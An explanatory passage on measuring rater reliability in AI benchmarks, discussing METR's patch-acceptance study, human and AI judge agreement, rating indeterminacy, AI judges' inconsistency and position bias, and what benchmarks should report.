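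METR's main finding holds despite these doubts. On average, the models' scores on the automated tests were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%. Dividing the acceptance rate by 55% or 81% instead of 68% would give a gap of 16 or 30 points. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted as few as 40% of good AI patches. Allowing for false accepts would widen it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

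The result about progress is much weaker, as METR itself says. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only models that were state of the art when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

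The trend result also depends heavily on the adjustment. Before the adjustment, the difference in slopes was 15.5 points a year, which implies that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and acceptance rates by about 13. Dividing acceptance rates by 55% would make the difference about 5 points, and dividing them by 81% would make it about 13. A slower rise in acceptance also doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers see less improvement in the models. On average, maintainers accepted about 40% as many patches as passed the tests. If that proportion had stayed constant, acceptance would have risen by 11 points a year, slightly less than it did.

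METR also cautions that its study does not establish a limit on what the models can do, because they had only one attempt and, unlike human developers, could not respond to feedback. It adds that maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and that later models may do better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest one tested. METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter after seeing several patches for the same problem. It assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which was wrong for one of the 27 problems in a small check.

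Repeat ratings would have improved the adjustment. If each maintainer had reviewed a random sample of AI patches again some weeks later, including ones they had first rejected, METR could have estimated how consistently maintainers judge AI patches instead of using a figure from human-written ones.

### Firm conclusions from noisy raters

Low reliability doesn't prevent a firm conclusion if the difference between the systems is large enough. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with 17 practising hearing specialists. Both talked to the same simulated patients in 58 cases. Four audiologists scored the transcripts, two per transcript, without knowing which were the AI's. The reliability of the overall score was only 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the average of two.

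Even so, the AI's average score was higher in all 58 cases, by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale. When the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI's scored higher in 107 of 115 pairs (93%), with three ties. Reliability describes how well raters distinguish individual transcripts, but this comparison depends only on the average difference. Averaging over 58 cases reduces the standard error of that difference to about 0.10 points.

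The same thing can happen in the invented example. Suppose A leads B by 0.5 points. A single rater would still score B's answer higher on about 37% of the prompts, and one rater's scores have a reliability of only 0.44 for ranking the outputs. But if four raters each score every output once, the lead has a standard error of 0.138 points, which includes the variation in raters' preferences between the systems. The lead is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

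The size of the AI audiologist's lead with other raters is less certain. All four raters scored the AI higher, but by margins ranging from 0.64 to 2.34 points. The AI's lead was 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English, but Li and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the rater. The rater who gave the AI the 2.34-point lead scored only Chinese consultations, and without that rater the Chinese lead falls to about 1.3 points.

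Agreement among the raters also doesn't prove that the AI is the better audiologist. Another AI model simulated the patients, and the researchers had used the raters' 21-item scoring form to develop the system, so its development had already favored the behavior that earns points on the form. The researchers also identify several of the system's rules that clinicians would have to revise, including one against referring a patient urgently again once a specialist has assessed a sudden symptom, even if the patient gets worse.

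### High reliability without validity

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher reliability. People compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The researchers collected 18,576 judgements on 258 conversations, repeatedly split the conversations into random halves, and estimated the popularity of the four positions from each half. The *split-half reliability* of overall preference, which measures how well the two sets of estimates match, was 0.975 when the advertisement was labelled "sponsored" and 0.966 when it was not.

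These figures are four averages, each based on many judgements. They support a conclusion such as "people dislike advertisements at the start", but do not show whether two people would agree about a particular answer, because the total works out at only one judgement per question for each pair. The researchers warn that the figures are not a ceiling on human performance.

The study also shows why reliability is limited evidence of validity. One question asked people which advertisement they would be more likely to click if they had to choose. The answers were very stable across the halves, but they record what people say they would do, and only data on real clicks could show whether they would do it.

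### Human agreement is not a ceiling for AI judges

Many benchmarks use an AI judge in place of raters and check it against people. Researchers sometimes treat the agreement between two people as the most that a judge could achieve. The invented example shows why that is wrong. Two raters' scores correlate at 0.44, and both sets of scores contain noise. A perfect judge, whose scores equal the quality of each output, adds no noise of its own, so its correlation with one rater is higher:

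√(output quality / variance of one rater's scores) = √(0.80 / 1.80) = 0.67

A perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of √0.76, or 0.87, with the average of four raters. A judge that had also learned one rater's stable preferences could reach √0.61, or 0.78, with that rater. Rater errors limit agreement on labels too. If two raters each give the wrong verdict 11.3% of the time, independently of each other, they agree on 80% of the answers, while a perfect judge would agree with either of them on 89%.

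Suppose an AI judge's scores correlate at 0.50 with a single rater's, which is higher than the agreement between human raters. Dividing 0.50 by 0.67 gives an estimate of 0.75 for the judge's correlation with the quality of the outputs, which is still far from perfect. A single rater's correlation with quality is 0.67, so the company could reasonably prefer the judge to one rater, though not to the average of four.

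If all the raters hold the false belief about freezing insulin, a judge that grades the point correctly will score worse on this test than one that makes the same mistake.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Checking a judge against people is even harder when the instructions allow several answers but the form accepts only one label. For example, a rater may think a comment is toxic on one reading and harmless on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compare *forced choice*, where the rater picks one label, with a *response set*, where the rater ticks every label that could reasonably apply.

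Suppose people consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for a comment, but choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. One judge considers only "not toxic" reasonable and picks it. Another considers both labels reasonable, as people do, but picks "toxic". Only the first judge matches people's forced choice, but the second would be better for a website that wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic.

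Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets cannot be recovered from forced choices unless the instructions say how to choose when more than one answer seems reasonable. In their experiments on 11 rating tasks with nine AI models, choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement led to performance up to 31% worse than choosing it by response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, the best judge on a toxicity task ranked second to last under forced choice.

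However, the researchers simulated these response sets because they had only existing forced-choice labels. They varied how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. The experiments therefore show how badly the usual check can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does.

They recommend including a "maybe" option on the form and explaining when to use it. If that is impossible, raters can tick all reasonable labels (a response set), though this takes more effort. Researchers who already have forced-choice data can collect both forced-choice ratings and response sets for a small sample of items. In the simulations, collecting both for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

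Indeterminacy probably also explains some occasion noise. A rater who finds both labels reasonable may choose one today and the other in two weeks, without having been careless or changed their mind. Asking raters for response sets on both occasions would distinguish these cases from real changes of opinion.

### AI judges that contradict themselves

AI judges can be inconsistent too. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open-weight models judge the same material three times with the same instructions and settings. Krippendorff's alpha between the runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the models judged whether summaries were faithful to their source, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose the better of two chatbot conversations. In the conversation task, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

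Taking the majority of three runs raised the judges' accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning off the randomness made them slightly less accurate than an average single run with it on. A judge that gives the same answer every time may repeat an error that a majority vote over varied runs would have corrected.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same comparison. About a third of the comparisons had no deviations, while 28% had a deviation rate above 20%. At a rate of 20%, two verdicts drawn at random would differ 32% of the time. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and varied the order of the answers,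 so these figures include order effects as well as random variation, and they come from unusually close comparisons.

Newer models also fail a separate test, which swaps the order of the two answers. Ai and colleagues tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the advertising comparisons. After a swap, the judges' verdicts were inconsistent with their original ones in 31.4% of cases on average, and in 24.4% at best. Most of the judges also preferred advertisements at the end of the answer far more strongly than people did. A majority vote of all eight was still less accurate than a small model trained on people's choices.

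The flip rate alone does not show whether a judge is guessing or favouring a position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI models compare summaries of 200 science articles in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times, and therefore different summaries, in 24% to 53% of pairs. Random guessing would do so in about 50% of pairs, split evenly between the two positions. But the judge with the 53% rate chose the first position both times in 52% of pairs and the second position both times in only 1%. It strongly preferred the first position, which was next to the article in the screen layout given to the model.

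Letting the judge answer "equal", with no other change, increased the total inconsistency in six of eight settings, because judges often called a pair equal in one order but not the other. The most consistent judges had this option, assessed the summaries on separate criteria, and wrote an analysis before deciding. Their inconsistency was 44% to 65% lower than when they used the same criteria without the "equal" option or the analysis. But they called the summaries equal in both orders in more than half of the cases, and named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so they don't claim that the more consistent judges agree better with people.

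### What a benchmark should report

A reader needs to know which figures support which claim. Suppose the company finds that A leads B by 0.5 points after its four raters have scored every output twice, two weeks apart. With the invented variances and the same 0.2-point preferences between the systems, its report could contain the following:

| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and raters | 100 prompts, one output per system and prompt, four raters |
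| A's lead according to each rater | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 points |
| 95% interval for A's lead, with these four raters | 0.33 to 0.67 points |
| 95% interval for A's lead, with other raters like them | 0.24 to 0.76 points |
| Within-rater standard deviation | 0.84 points (95% interval 0.80 to 0.88) |
| Correlation between two raters' single scores | 0.44 |
| Reliability of an output's average score | 0.83 for ranking, 0.75 for absolute scores |

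The second interval for A's lead treats the size of the raters' preferences as known. If the company has to estimate it from only four raters, the interval should be wider. Either way, the figures support the claim that people like these raters prefer A's answers on average, but not that A's answers deserve at least a 4, because another four raters could easily be half a point stricter.

A benchmark that reports a win rate or pass rate should give the raw percentage next to the corrected one, as METR does, along with the error rates used in the correction and the number of labelled answers used to estimate them. The interval around the corrected percentage should include the uncertainty in those error rates. If the benchmark compares systems, it should estimate the error rates separately for each system, or at least test whether they differ. If it reports a trend, it should state whether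 the same raters judged every release and whether the result holds when individual models or raters are left out.

A benchmark that uses an AI judge should also report the exact model and settings, the number of runs per item, how often the verdict changed between identical runs, and how often it changed when the order of the answers was swapped. Zarei and colleagues recommend reporting inconsistency together with the share of pairs on which the judge names a consistent winner, since a judge that called every pair equal would be perfectly consistent but useless. The judge's agreement with people should appear next to the agreement that a perfect judge would reach with the same number of raters per item.

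Individual ratings are the most useful thing to publish, with anonymous rater identifiers, the time of each rating and a marker for repeats. Other researchers can then calculate reliability for claims that the benchmark's creators did not have in mind.
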